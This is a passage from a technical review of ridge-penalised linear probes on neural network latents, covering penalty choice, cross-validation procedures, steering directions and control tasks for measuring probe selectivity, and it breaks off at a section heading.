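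Lee and Kondor argue that a probe family should not depend on coordinates in this way. If a probe f reads a property from a latent h, and g, an invertible linear map plus a shift, turns h into h′, then the probe f(g⁻¹(h′)) gives every input the same score as f(h). A probe family is affine-invariant if it contains the second probe whenever it contains the first. Without this property, the same information can look accessible in one coordinate system and inaccessible in another. The problem remains even with a single frozen model, because its coordinates are one of many equivalent choices.

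They also prove that, among families of continuous functions that form a finite-dimensional linear space, the only nonzero affine-invariant ones are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes with an intercept are the degree-1 case. When they converted full quadratic probes to new coordinates, they reproduced the scores to machine precision, but probes restricted to a few selected products of coordinates failed the same test.

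A ridge probe can still represent every linear function, so an invertible linear change of the latent's coordinates leaves the set of functions available to it unchanged. But the penalty determines which function the probe learns from a finite sample, and only rotations and reflections preserve the sum of squared weights that it penalises. This is a reason not to read a ridge score as a coordinate-free measure of what a latent encodes. The argument is weaker when samples are plentiful, because the penalty then has little effect. The theorem that motivates it also covers only final-layer latents of networks with matching outputs.

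Standardising the coordinates to unit variance removes part of the ridge penalty's dependence on scale. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this before fitting ridge-penalised classifiers to language-model latents, so that a few high-variance coordinates do not dominate the choice of penalty. However, variance can still differ greatly between directions that combine several coordinates. If two standardised coordinates have a correlation of 0.99, their sum has 199 times the variance of their difference. Standardising also makes the score depend on rotations of the latent, because rotating it changes the standard deviation of each coordinate.

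Whitening rescales the latent so that every direction has the same variance. This removes the dependence on coordinates completely, but it can make the probe predict less well if the covariance is estimated from the training samples. When the number of samples n exceeds the width p, all the singular values are then equal, and the penalty multiplies every least-squares weight by the same number. For independent Gaussian coordinates of width 768, with 1,000 samples and a population R-squared of 0.8, this uniform shrinkage reaches an R-squared of at most 0.44, compared with 0.56 for ordinary ridge. With 800 samples, it reaches 0.11, compared with 0.50.

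Researchers can avoid most of this loss by estimating the covariance from a much larger unlabelled set, since a frozen model produces latents for unlabelled inputs too. The whitened training samples then still have unequal singular values, so the penalty can still suppress the badly measured directions. However, whitening gives up any advantage from a target that lies in the high-variance directions.

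### When the best penalty is zero or negative

The low-variance directions of a very wide latent can act like a built-in ridge penalty, so adding a positive penalty does not always help. Kobak and colleagues show that the best penalty can be negative.

One of their theorems explains why. When p exceeds n, the minimum-norm weights are Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹y, and the ridge weights are Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹y. If we append a very large number of random coordinates to the latent, each with a tiny variance, so that the variances add up to λ, each sample's squared length grows by about λ, while the inner products between different samples barely change. The new coordinates therefore add approximately λI to HHᵀ, and the minimum-norm solution gives the original coordinates their ridge weights, although the probe has no explicit penalty.

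If the low-variance directions of a real latent already supply a penalty λ₀ in this way and the best total is λ*, the best penalty to add is λ* − λ₀, which is negative when λ₀ exceeds λ*. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* derives an expression of the same form for data with added noise. Kobak and colleagues prove that the best penalty is negative when n is far below p and the covariance is spiked, meaning that a few directions have much more variance than the rest. Hastie and colleagues find that the best penalty approaches zero for very wide latents in a related model, where a few hidden factors drive both the latent and the target.

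These results require the large true weights to lie in the high-variance directions. Hastie and colleagues show that if the weights are unrelated to those directions, the best penalty in large samples is always positive. *On the Optimal Weighted $\ell_2$ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) covers both cases in one theory and describes the best penalty when its strength can differ by direction. It leaves open how to build a weighted penalty from the training data alone that gives better predictions than equal shrinkage.

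Kim and Oh make a different case for negative penalties, which applies to small datasets whose predictive signal lies in weak directions. With a negative λ, the shrinkage factor exceeds 1, so the penalty enlarges the weights, most of all in the weakest directions. When the loss is averaged over examples, λ must stay above minus the smallest eigenvalue of the training covariance. As λ approaches that limit, the effective degrees of freedom grow without bound, and at the limit the objective no longer has a unique minimum. In their experiments on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, negative penalties helped under the conditions the theory predicts, but not in general.

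The two arguments apply to different probes. Kobak and colleagues' argument requires p to be far above n, whereas Kim and Oh's allows a negative penalty only if the training latents vary in all p directions. Kim and Oh's central theorem also shows when it helps to lower a positive baseline penalty that shrinks too much, which does not by itself imply that the total penalty should be negative. When n exceeds p and the linear model is correct, least squares is already unbiased, so a negative total penalty adds both bias and variance.

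For a probe with fewer samples than that, we can't assume the optimal penalty is positive or negative. A latent of width 4,096 with 300 labelled samples meets Kobak and colleagues' conditions if its leading directions predict the target. A positive default penalty may then lower the score slightly, but using no penalty near the interpolation peak usually lowers it much more.

### Keeping only the leading components

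Another way to suppress weak directions is to discard them. The researcher computes the principal components of the latents, keeps the m with the highest variance and fits the probe to those by least squares. The shrinkage factor is then 1 for the first m directions and 0 for the others, instead of falling gradually as it does under ridge.

Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, analyse a version in which the components come from unlabelled samples and the regression uses a separate labelled set. This suits probing, where labels are often scarcer than latents. They assume one high-variance direction and derive the large-sample error, which has three sources besides the noise on new samples:

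- The probe misses signal in the discarded directions and, if m exceeds the number of labelled samples, some of the signal in the retained ones.
- Discarded directions that correlate with retained ones leak into the fit and distort its weights.
- Noise makes the estimated weights vary, and the discarded signal that does not leak acts as additional noise.

The variance peaks when m, rather than p, equals the number of labelled samples, so choosing a small m avoids the interpolation peak without a ridge penalty. Njaradi and colleagues find that maximal compression predicts best when unlabelled data is abundant and labels are few. When unlabelled data is scarce, the estimated components may point in the wrong directions, and keeping more of them is better. The researchers report similar behaviour in autoencoders and in linear probes on pretrained language models.

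How truncation compares with ridge depends on where the signal lies. Suppose a probe uses 100 directions from a representation of width 768, with 1,000 labelled samples and a population R-squared of 0.8. If these directions contain all the signal, the Gaussian formula gives a score of about 0.78, almost the population value. If all 768 directions have equal variance and the signal is spread evenly across them, the 100 directions contain only 13 per cent of it, and the score is about zero. In that case, keeping all 768 directions scores 0.14, and keeping fewer does no better. The best ridge probe scores 0.56.

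Truncation also depends on the coordinates, since rescaling the latent changes which components come first. A fixed penalty on the summed loss has less effect as the number of labelled samples grows, so a ridge probe eventually recovers a target in a weak direction. If truncation has discarded that direction, no number of labels will recover it unless the researcher increases m.

### Using the weights as a steering direction

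Some researchers use a probe's weights to steer a network's output as well as to measure what its latents encode. To steer, they add a multiple of the weight vector to the latent and let the network continue from there. The effect depends on the direction of the weights, and the probe that scores best on held-out data may not give the best direction.

Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026), in *Molecules Meet Language*, chose ordinary least squares for this reason. They trained a network to compress text descriptions of molecules into latents and reconstruct the text, then fitted linear probes for chemical properties to the latents. They point out that a ridge penalty may shrink or rotate the weight vector. Shrinking alone is harmless because they rescale the vector to length 1 before steering, but shrinking its components unequally turns it towards the high-variance directions. In the three-direction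 example above, least-squares weights of 1, 1 and 1 become 0.90, 0.50 and 0.01 on average, a rotation of about 38 degrees.

The least-squares directions were tested by moving the latents of 50 molecules along each one, decoding the results and recalculating the property. Six properties, including estimated fat solubility and polar surface area, changed steadily as intended. This is stronger evidence than a high R-squared that a direction can be used for steering, because a probe can predict a property from a direction that doesn't affect the decoder's output.

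Elabid and colleagues also report that ridge raised the mean R-squared over 14 properties from 0.707 to 0.741. The penalty itself probably did not cause this gain, and the two sets of fits may differ in some other respect. They trained on 635,522 molecules with latents of width 256, and at that size the Gaussian formula gives a loss from estimation error of about 0.0001. Even the largest penalty in their search grid, 1,000, would shrink a standardised direction of average variance by less than 0.2 per cent. The choice between ridge and least squares should therefore have made little difference to their steering directions, except through any directions with extremely low variance.

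With few samples, the case for least squares is much weaker, because noise also rotates the weight vector. Gao and colleagues studied language models in this setting, using two-class targets. On a wide latent, a linear probe can often separate the classes perfectly. The unregularised logistic loss then has no minimum, and the weights can grow without limit. A ridge penalty guarantees a finite solution. Gao and colleagues chose the penalty's strength on validation data and divided each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate to return to the original scale. They then normalised the result and used it for steering.

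The stability of the directions was measured by repeatedly dropping 20 per cent of the labelled samples, refitting the probe and calculating the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the median similarity was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a preset one. The difference between the class means, a simpler steering direction, was more stable on average, but its classification accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower across the full set of models and datasets.

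At λ = 0, the ridge probe is the least-squares probe. As λ grows, its weight vector turns towards Hᵀy, the direction of the covariances between the coordinates and the target. When the target has two classes and the latents have not been standardised, this is the direction of the difference between the class means, so λ sets where the probe lies between least squares and the mean difference.

Stability alone does not show which position on that path is best. Two of Gao and colleagues' reduced training sets share about 80 per cent of their samples, so their directions are more similar than directions from independent data would be. A strong penalty also turns every fit towards the same high-variance directions, which raises the similarity even if the target lies elsewhere. Gao and colleagues therefore also steered text generation from 100 neutral film prompts, with three random seeds each,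 and had a language model judge the results. Among the valid outputs, their directions changed the sentiment more than those of a competing method, Gaussian Concept Subspace, with comparable text quality.

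## Choosing the penalty strength on held-out data

The best penalty depends on the unknown noise in the target, so researchers try several values of λ and keep the one that gives the best predictions on held-out samples. A badly run search can make a comparison between models unfair, because the same mistake can lower one model's score far more than another's.

### The procedure

A complete search has seven steps:

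1. Reserve a test set and leave it untouched until the end.
2. Split the remaining samples into a fitting part and a validation part, and keep all samples from one group (an episode, an image or a named entity) on the same side.
3. Compute each coordinate's mean and standard deviation on the fitting part, and standardise both parts with those numbers.
4. Fit one ridge probe for each λ on a logarithmic grid, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.
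5. Choose the λ whose probe has the lowest squared error on the validation part.
6. Standardise again and refit the probe with that λ on all samples outside the test set.
7. Score the refitted probe once on the test set.

Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) follow this order in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, but with five folds instead of a single split. They saved vision networks at several points in training and used ridge probes to predict the size of the finished network's error on each example. In one task, the network estimated the orientation of surfaces in photographs. The probes trained on 83,712 pixels from 327 images, and the test set had the same number of pixels from 327 other images. The folds kept each image's pixels together because pixels from the same photograph resemble each other.

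### What each step prevents

Reporting a probe's score on the same data used to choose λ makes the score too high, and a separate test set removes this bias. The bias is usually small when researchers choose only λ, because neighbouring values give nearly the same predictions. It grows when they also choose a layer. Suppose 32 layers predict a target equally well and each measured R-squared has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 32 scores will then be about 0.04 too high on average. Barenholtz avoided this by choosing the layer on validation samples from the training data. When he held out whole continents, he fixed the layer in advance.

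Splitting a group across the training and held-out data distorts the choice of λ as well as the score. In the earlier example, 1,000 distinct frames each appear twice. If researchers leave out one row at a time, its copy stays in the training set, so fitting that copy's noise improves the held-out score. In large samples, the search then picks a λ about one-fifteenth of the best value and estimates R-squared at 0.88, which is higher than any linear readout could reach on new data. The chosen probe would score 0.33 on new data. Leaving out both copies together would lead to the best λ and a score of 0.56.

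The validation split should also resemble the test. In Barenholtz's continent test, leaving out one training continent at a time would have matched the test better than leaving out single places, although the scores would probably still have been poor with a larger λ.

Standardising features before the split leaks little information when there are many samples, because the means and standard deviations are computed without the targets. Selecting coordinates by their correlation with the target before the split leaks much more, because the validation targets then affect which coordinates the probe uses.

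Coordinates that hardly vary need care even when the order is right. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, fitted ridge regressions from the latents of vision networks to human brain responses, and added 10⁻⁸ to every standard deviation to prevent division by zero. A constant coordinate then becomes a column of zeros with a ridge weight of zero. A coordinate that varies only through rounding error is more dangerous. If its standard deviation on the fitting part is 10⁻⁷, a single activation of 1 in the validation part becomes a standardised value of about nine million.

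Squared error is the right criterion for choosing λ if the final score is R-squared, because correlation ignores errors of scale. Mehta and Bonner reported correlations but selected λ by squared error. The λ chosen by either criterion may not be the one with the highest selectivity, which is the difference between the probe's performance on a real task and on its control task.

Leaving the validation samples out of the final fit wastes their labels. For example, with 1,000 samples outside the test set, a representation of width 768 and a population R-squared of 0.8, a tuned probe fitted to 800 of the samples has an expected score of 0.50. Refitting it on all 1,000 raises the expected score to 0.56.

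### Four ways to hold samples out

The table compares the common methods for 1,000 samples outside the test set.

| Method | Samples in each fit | Fits per λ | Respects groups | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single split, 20 per cent held out | 800 | 1 | Yes | The result depends on one split |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 800 | 5 | Yes | Every fit has fewer samples than the final probe |
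| Leave-one-out | 999 | 1, with a shortcut | Only in a block version | Near-duplicates stay in the training set |
| Generalised cross-validation | 1,000 | 1 | No | It assumes that all samples have similar leverage |

Using more folds brings the training set for each fit closer in size to the one used for the final fit, but requires more computation. *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators* (2023) proves an error bound for ridge regression tuned by K-fold cross-validation, which reflects the bias-variance trade-off in choosing K. In its experiments, five folds were enough to come close to the theoretical optimum.

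Leave-one-out seems to need 1,000 fits for every λ, but ridge allows a shortcut. The fitted values are a fixed matrix times the targets, ŷ = Sy, with

$$S = H\left(H^\top H+\lambda I\right)^{-1}H^\top$$

The diagonal entry S_ii is the leverage of sample i, which is how much the prediction for that sample changes per unit change in its target.

1. Fit the probe without sample i, and call its prediction for that sample ŷ₋ᵢ.
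2. Put the sample back with ŷ₋ᵢ in place of its real target. The probe already fits this point exactly, so the weights do not change.
3. Restore the real target. The prediction moves by S_ii times the change, so ŷᵢ = ŷ₋ᵢ + S_ii(yᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ).

Rearranging gives the error on the left-out sample from a single fit to all the data:

$$y_i-\hat{y}_{-i} = \frac{y_i-\hat{y}_i}{1-S_{ii}}$$

Dividing a residual of 0.2 by one minus its leverage of 0.6 gives a leave-one-out error of 0.5. Fitting an intercept adds 1/n to each leverage. One singular value decomposition is enough to compute the residuals and leverages for every λ on the grid.

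The same argument works for a group of samples G. The group's held-out errors are (I − S_GG)⁻¹(y_G − ŷ_G), where S_GG is the block of S for those samples. Researchers can therefore leave out one episode at a time without refitting the probe. Both shortcuts, however, use the same standardisation for every split.

When p exceeds n and there is no penalty, every residual is 0 and every leverage is 1, so the leave-one-out shortcut gives 0/0. For the minimum-norm solution, Hastie and colleagues instead compute the i-th leave-one-out error by dividing the i-th entry of K⁻¹y by the i-th diagonal entry of K⁻¹, where K = HHᵀ.

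Generalised cross-validation replaces each leverage with the average leverage, which is the effective degrees of freedom divided by n. Golub, Heath and Wahba (1979), in *Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter*, proposed it for this purpose:

$$\mathrm{GCV}(\lambda)=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\left(1-\mathrm{df}(\lambda)/n\right)^2}$$

The NAG numerical library computes the criterion as ns/(n − γ)², where s is the sum of squared residuals and γ is the effective degrees of freedom. In the running example, with 1,000 samples and λ = 192, the training error is 0.092 times the target's variance and the probe has 541 effective degrees of freedom. Dividing 0.092 by (1 − 541/1,000)² gives 0.436, or an R-squared of 0.56, which matches the expected score on new samples.

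If a few samples have much higher leverage than the rest, as happens when a unit is active in only one sample, leave-one-out is safer than generalized cross-validation because it corrects each residual separately. Software descriptions often mix up the two names. Barenholtz, for instance, calls the method in scikit-learn "generalized (efficient leave-one-out) cross-validation".

### What is proved for wide latents

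Hastie and colleagues prove that, for independent samples, tuning by leave-one-out reaches the same large-sample error as the best penalty when p grows in proportion to n. This eases the concern that a correction based on training error could be unreliable when the probe nearly interpolates its data, since the numerator and denominator of the formula then both approach zero. Their convergence result excludes λ = 0.

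Patil and colleagues proved in 2021 that generalised and leave-one-out cross-validation both converge to the true prediction error across a range of λ that includes zero and some negative values. Convergence is uniform, meaning that the largest difference between the estimated and true errors anywhere in the range shrinks to zero. Without uniform convergence, a search could settle on a λ whose error cross-validation badly underestimates. Their result assumes a linear model, but a probing target is seldom an exact linear function of the latent plus independent noise. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (2026) addresses misspecified models, which are closer to probing.

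These results hold in the limit, but a researcher has one finite dataset. *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) bounds the gap between generalised cross-validation and the true error at finite sample sizes, even when training and test error are far apart. The bound requires the linear signal to have bounded variance, but the weights may be large. The only other assumption is a hypothesis about how the sample covariance behaves, with no separate assumption about the ratio of width to samples. *Error bounds in estimating the out-of-sample prediction error using leave-one-out cross validation* (2020) reaches a similarly favourable conclusion for leave-one-out in high dimensions and for approximations to it that take less computation.

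None of this protects against correlated samples. Leave-one-out gives misleading results on the duplicated frames above however many there are, so grouped folds are the better choice for data from episodes, video or pixels.

### The range and spacing of the grid

A logarithmic grid suits ridge because each shrinkage factor depends on the ratio of λ to a squared singular value. Raising λ by a factor of 81 shrinks the weight along a direction from 90 per cent of its least-squares value to 10 per cent.

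The spacing of the grid values matters less than their range. With one value per factor of ten, the nearest grid value can differ from the best λ by a factor of about 3.2. In the running example, a difference that large lowers R-squared from 0.56 to about 0.51. Twenty values over five factors of ten reduce the worst loss in R-squared to less than 0.005.

If the largest penalty tried is too small, the score can drop much more. The Python library nidl (2025), which trains neural networks on brain images, includes a ridge probe that by default tries only λ = 0.1, 1 and 10. The next table shows the scores with that grid, calculated from the large-sample formulas, for the three models from the earlier example, whose latents all have a population R-squared of 0.8. Each probe is trained on 1,000 samples whose coordinates have unit variance, and λ times the sum of squared weights is added to a loss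 summed over samples.

| Width | No penalty | Best of 0.1, 1 and 10 | Best λ | Score at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 128 | 0.66 |
| 1,024 | −7.91 | −0.15 | 256 | 0.48 |
| 4,096 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1,024 | 0.15 |

With the short grid, the model of width 1,024 ranks last, with a negative score, although it ranks second when its probe is properly tuned. In all three cases the search picks 10, the largest value in the grid. A chosen λ at the edge of the grid is therefore a sign that the grid may be too narrow, and the usual remedy is to extend it and search again. Some searches will still end at an edge. If the latent has no linear relationship to the target, the error keeps falling as λ grows. With far more samples than coordinates, all small values of λ give nearly the same probe, so the choice among them is arbitrary.

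Recent studies differ widely in the values they try:

| Source | Width | Grid | Ratio between neighbours | How λ is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekhar and Melnyk | 128 or 192 | 10 values, 10⁻⁶ to 10³ | 10 | Five folds, grouped by image |
| Barenholtz, standard grid | 300 | 20 values, 10⁻² to 10³ | 1.8 | Leave-one-out |
| Barenholtz, place and person data and transformer activations | 300 to 4,096 | 29 values, 10⁻² to 10⁵ | 1.8 | Leave-one-out |
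| Mehta and Bonner | Up to 4,096 | 20 values, 10² to 10⁸ | 2.1 | Five folds, separately for each target |
| nidl default | Set by the network | 0.1, 1 and 10 | 10 | Five folds |

These ranges are hard to judge without knowing the width, the noise and the scale of the coordinates. For uncorrelated coordinates of unit variance, the best λ is roughly p(1 − R²_pop)/R²_pop, where p is the width and R²_pop is the population R-squared. At width 4,096, this is about 1,000 when R²_pop is 0.8 and about 37,000 when it is 0.1. Barenholtz's extension to 10⁵ covers both values. Single brain measurements are noisy, so Mehta and Bonner's grid can safely start at 100. Its upper end of 10⁸ is so large that, with their 9,000 images or fewer, every direction would keep at most about 27 per cent of its unpenalised weight.

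Most of the penalties in Chandrasekhar and Melnyk's grid are too small to make much difference. In their image-classification task, which had 5,000 samples and latents of width 192, the seven values from 10⁻⁶ to 1 would give almost identical probes unless some coordinates were nearly collinear. The largest value, 1,000, may be too low for the untrained network. The squared correlation between that network's probe predictions and the target was 0.011, and if the population R-squared were 0.01, the best λ would be about 19,000. By the same formulas, stopping at 1,000 would lower R-squared by about 0.02. That can't explain their finding, because the squared correlation rose to 0.189 by the end of training, and much of the damage from too small a penalty doesn't affect correlation.

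### One penalty for all models or all targets

Giving every model the same λ favours the model whose scale and noise happen to suit that value. Suppose two models have identical latents of width 768, except that the second model's activations are ten times as large. The best λ for the second is 100 times the best for the first. If researchers fit both with λ = 192 on 1,000 samples, the first scores 0.56 and the second 0.18, although they carry the same information. Standardising removes the difference in scale, but not differences in width or noise. A fair comparison should use the same search procedure and a sufficiently wide grid for every model. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk ran a separate search for every checkpoint and training run, so that the probe could adapt to each representation.

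Using one λ for all targets causes a similar problem. The table gives expected scores at width 768 with 1,000 samples, again for uncorrelated coordinates of unit variance.

| Target | λ = 192 | λ = 6,912 |
|---|---|---|
| Population R² = 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Population R² = 0.1 | −0.47 | 0.01 |

Tuning λ for the easy target makes the probe for the hard one worse than a constant, and tuning it for the hard target removes most of the readable signal from the easy one. If software picks a single λ by summing squared errors across targets, the target with the largest variance has the most influence, so longitude would usually outweigh latitude when both are in degrees.

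Choosing a separate penalty for each target adds little computation, because all targets for one latent share the same singular value decomposition. Mehta and Bonner chose a penalty for each voxel, a small volume of brain tissue in a scan. Each participant had between 2,415 and 4,834 usable voxels in each of the two visual regions studied.

### The units of λ and the refit

Conventions for λ differ in more than whether the loss is summed or averaged. Some tools halve the squared error, and *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators* divides it by twice the number of coordinates. Each row below describes the same probe, with 1,000 samples and width 768.

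| Error term in the objective | Penalty term | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | λ × squared weights | 192 |
| Half the sum of squared errors | λ × squared weights | 96 |
| Sum divided by the number of samples | λ × squared weights | 0.192 |
| Sum divided by twice the width | λ/2 × squared weights | 0.25 |

Copying a λ of 192 chosen for a summed loss into a tool that averages the loss over samples is equivalent to using a summed-loss penalty of 192,000. This shrinks each weight to about 0.5% of its unregularised value, and the probe scores about 0.01. Copying the averaged-loss value, 0.192, into a tool that sums the loss leaves the probe almost unregularised, and it scores about 0.14. Rescaling the target does not change the best λ, because the ridge weights scale by the same factor.

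Units matter again at the refit, when the number of samples increases. If the true weights are about equally large in every direction, the best λ on the summed loss does not depend on n, so researchers can carry it over unchanged. On the mean loss they have to convert it:

$$\lambda_{\text{refit}} = \lambda_{\text{chosen}}\times\frac{n_{\text{fit}}}{n_{\text{refit}}}$$

A mean-loss λ of 0.24 chosen on 800 samples becomes 0.192 when the probe is refitted on 1,000. After K-fold cross-validation, the conversion multiplies λ by (K − 1)/K. *Ridge Regression* (Liu and Dobriban, 2019) studies the bias that arises because K-fold cross-validation tunes λ on smaller training sets, and proposes a simple correction. With five folds, omitting the conversion makes λ only 25 per cent too large, which changes the score in the running example by about 0.002. The omission matters more when λ is tuned on a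 small pilot sample and the probe is refitted on a much larger set.

When the signal lies mainly in a few directions, the best summed-loss penalty can change with the training-set size n, so searching again is safer than converting the old value. Mehta and Bonner repeated the search after enlarging the training set. Tuning by leave-one-out on all samples outside the test set avoids this problem almost entirely.

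### Noise in the chosen λ

The λ chosen on held-out data is an estimate and can vary considerably between splits. This often does little harm because the error curve is flat near its minimum. In the running example, halving or doubling the best λ lowers R-squared only from 0.56 to 0.54. With 200 validation samples, the probe's estimated squared error has a standard error of about 10 per cent, or 0.04 on the R-squared scale. Some of this noise cancels when probes with different λ are scored on the same samples, but enough can remain to change the chosen λ by a factor of two. A difference in chosen λ between two models is therefore not reliable evidence that they encode different information.

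Noise in the held-out score can change a study's conclusion. Gauran, Ombao and Yu (2024), in *Predictive Performance Test based on the Exhaustive Nested Cross-Validation for High-dimensional data*, tested whether the activity of 3,116 genes helped predict blood measurements in 64 rats. They repeated K-fold cross-validation with 500 random assignments of rats to folds. For two of the measurements, creatinine and alkaline phosphatase, the result was significant under some assignments but not others, with both five and ten folds. A probing study with a few dozen episodes and a wide latent has a similar ratio of features to samples. Averaging over many random partitions reduces this noise, and using the same partitions for every model makes the estimated differences between models more precise, but neither replaces more episodes.

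### When to use nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation replaces the single test set with an outer loop in which each fold is the test set once. An inner loop uses the remaining folds to choose λ. Every sample then contributes to the final score without having influenced the λ of the probe that predicts it. Five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 values of λ require 500 fits, plus five refits. If the inner loop uses the leave-one-out shortcut, five decompositions are enough, one per outer fold. Barenholtz's continent test used nested cross-validation, holding out continents in the outer loop and single places in the inner loop.

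Nested cross-validation is most worth the extra computation when there are few groups, because a single test set of three or four episodes would give a poor estimate of performance on new ones. It also helps when researchers choose a layer or preprocessing method along with λ, since all those choices then belong in the inner loop. With thousands of independent test samples, such as Chandrasekhar and Melnyk's 10,000 classification images, a single test set is simpler and accurate enough.

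Nested cross-validation can also be unnecessary when the latent is very narrow. Tognaccini, Saetta and Iaccarino (2026), in *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, compressed airflow data into latents with at most three coordinates and used ridge regression to predict quantities such as the wing's angle to the flow. They selected λ by K-fold cross-validation and computed R-squared from predictions on the validation folds, with no outer loop. Their simplest case had 55 samples and two coordinates, and R-squared was essentially 1. With so few weights, the choice of λ could hardly have inflated that score. Skipping the outer loop would be riskier with 55 samples and a latent of width 4,096.

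Nested cross-validation evaluates the procedure of choosing λ and fitting a probe rather than one particular probe, since each outer fold may choose a different λ. Gauran and colleagues cite a related result that, for least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error over other training sets from the same population rather than the error of the fitted probe. That average is usually more relevant for comparing representations, but its uncertainty is hard to estimate. The outer training sets overlap, so the fold scores are not independent, and no formula gives an unbiased standard error for K-fold cross-validation under every data distribution.

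## Control tasks and what a probe can learn by itself

Tuning the penalty on held-out samples limits how much noise a probe fits, but the probe may still score well by memorising training labels. The debate about how to detect this starts with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

### How a control task works

The method relies on the difference between a word type, which is a distinct word such as "dog", and a word token, which is one occurrence of that word in a text. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang build the control task in three steps:

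1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random for each type, using the tag frequencies of the real data.
3. Give every token the tag of its type, whatever the sentence.

The control task gives each word type a random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it occurs. The inputs and possible outputs are the same as in the real task, but grammar and meaning don't predict the tags. To tag a token correctly, the probe must identify the word from its latent and have memorised its tag during training. It can only guess at words missing from the training set. The best possible accuracy is therefore the share of test tokens whose types occur in the training set, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

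A second control task accompanies dependency edge prediction, in which the probe identifies the word that each word grammatically depends on. Each word type gets one of three rules at random: point to the word itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A fixed random position would not work because sentences differ in length.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. It is informative only because the control task gives every token of the same word type the same random label. If each token had its own random label, nothing learned in training would carry over to new tokens, and even a probe that could memorise a great deal would score at chance on them. Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the standard check in 2026, but they describe them loosely as assigning random labels to inputs, which omits the requirement that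 tokens of the same type share a label.

### The results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested the method on ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes a vector for each word in the context of its sentence. They fitted probes to its first contextual layer, using 39,832 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus with hand-checked grammatical labels. The table shows their tagging results as percentages. Dropout means setting a randomly chosen share of the probe's inputs and hidden units to zero during training.

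| Probe | Setting | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | Dropout of 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | Weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | Default, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer | Dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

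The default network with one hidden layer beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random tags. The network's small lead on real tags may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise. But the linear probe also memorises a great deal, giving the right random tag to 71.2 per cent of tokens.

Several limits on capacity raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy. One was to restrict the linear probe to rank 10, so that it compresses the latent to 10 numbers before predicting one of the 45 tags. Training on only 4,000 or 400 sentences helped in tagging, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of random tags, but it greatly reduced accuracy on dependency edges. Weight decay, which penalises squared weights as ridge does, worked for both tasks at well-chosen strengths. No method worked over a broad range of settings.

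Dropout, the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, slightly lowered the selectivity of networks with hidden layers in tagging. Early stopping had little effect on tagging, but it helped these networks on the dependency-edge task.

The default bilinear probe, the counterpart of the linear probe for dependency edges, has a selectivity of 16.7 in the paper's text but 6.6 in its table of results, where it scores 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control. In the table, 16.7 is the selectivity of the version with dropout, so dropout more than doubled the probe's selectivity. Dropout also did better than the weight decay that Hewitt and Liang chose using control tasks, which gave 7.9, so their statement that the chosen settings beat dropout in every case does not hold here.

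### Why a small generalisation gap is not enough

Researchers usually regularise a model to close the gap between its training and test scores. Hewitt and Liang point out that this does not ensure selectivity. Their one-hidden-layer probe scored 92.8 per cent on the control task in sentences it had not trained on, because it had memorised the random tags of words that recur in those sentences. A probe can therefore have similar training and test accuracy even if it does almost nothing but memorise.

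A tuned ridge penalty has the same limit. When validation samples share words, places or episodes with the training samples, tuning tends to select a penalty too weak to remove the answers the probe has memorised, as with the duplicated frames in the previous section.

### Comparing layers

Selectivity can reverse a ranking of representations. Hewitt and Liang also fitted linear tagging probes to ELMo's second layer and to an untrained network that received ELMo's context-free word vectors as input.

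| Latent | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on layer 1 are 0.6 points more accurate than probes on layer 2, but their selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Earlier studies had taken the higher accuracy as a sign that layer 1 represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input. Most words have one usual tag, so a probe that recognises the word can often guess the tag without information about the word's grammatical role.

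The control scores support the first half of this explanation, since random tags are harder to recover from layer 2 than from layer 1. They do not show that the probe on layer 1 used word identity when it tagged real words correctly. Hewitt and Liang also write that layer 2 is more selective for all probes on both tasks, but their bilinear probe is an exception, with a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2, and accuracies of 89.7 and 84.5 respectively.

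### Objections to control tasks

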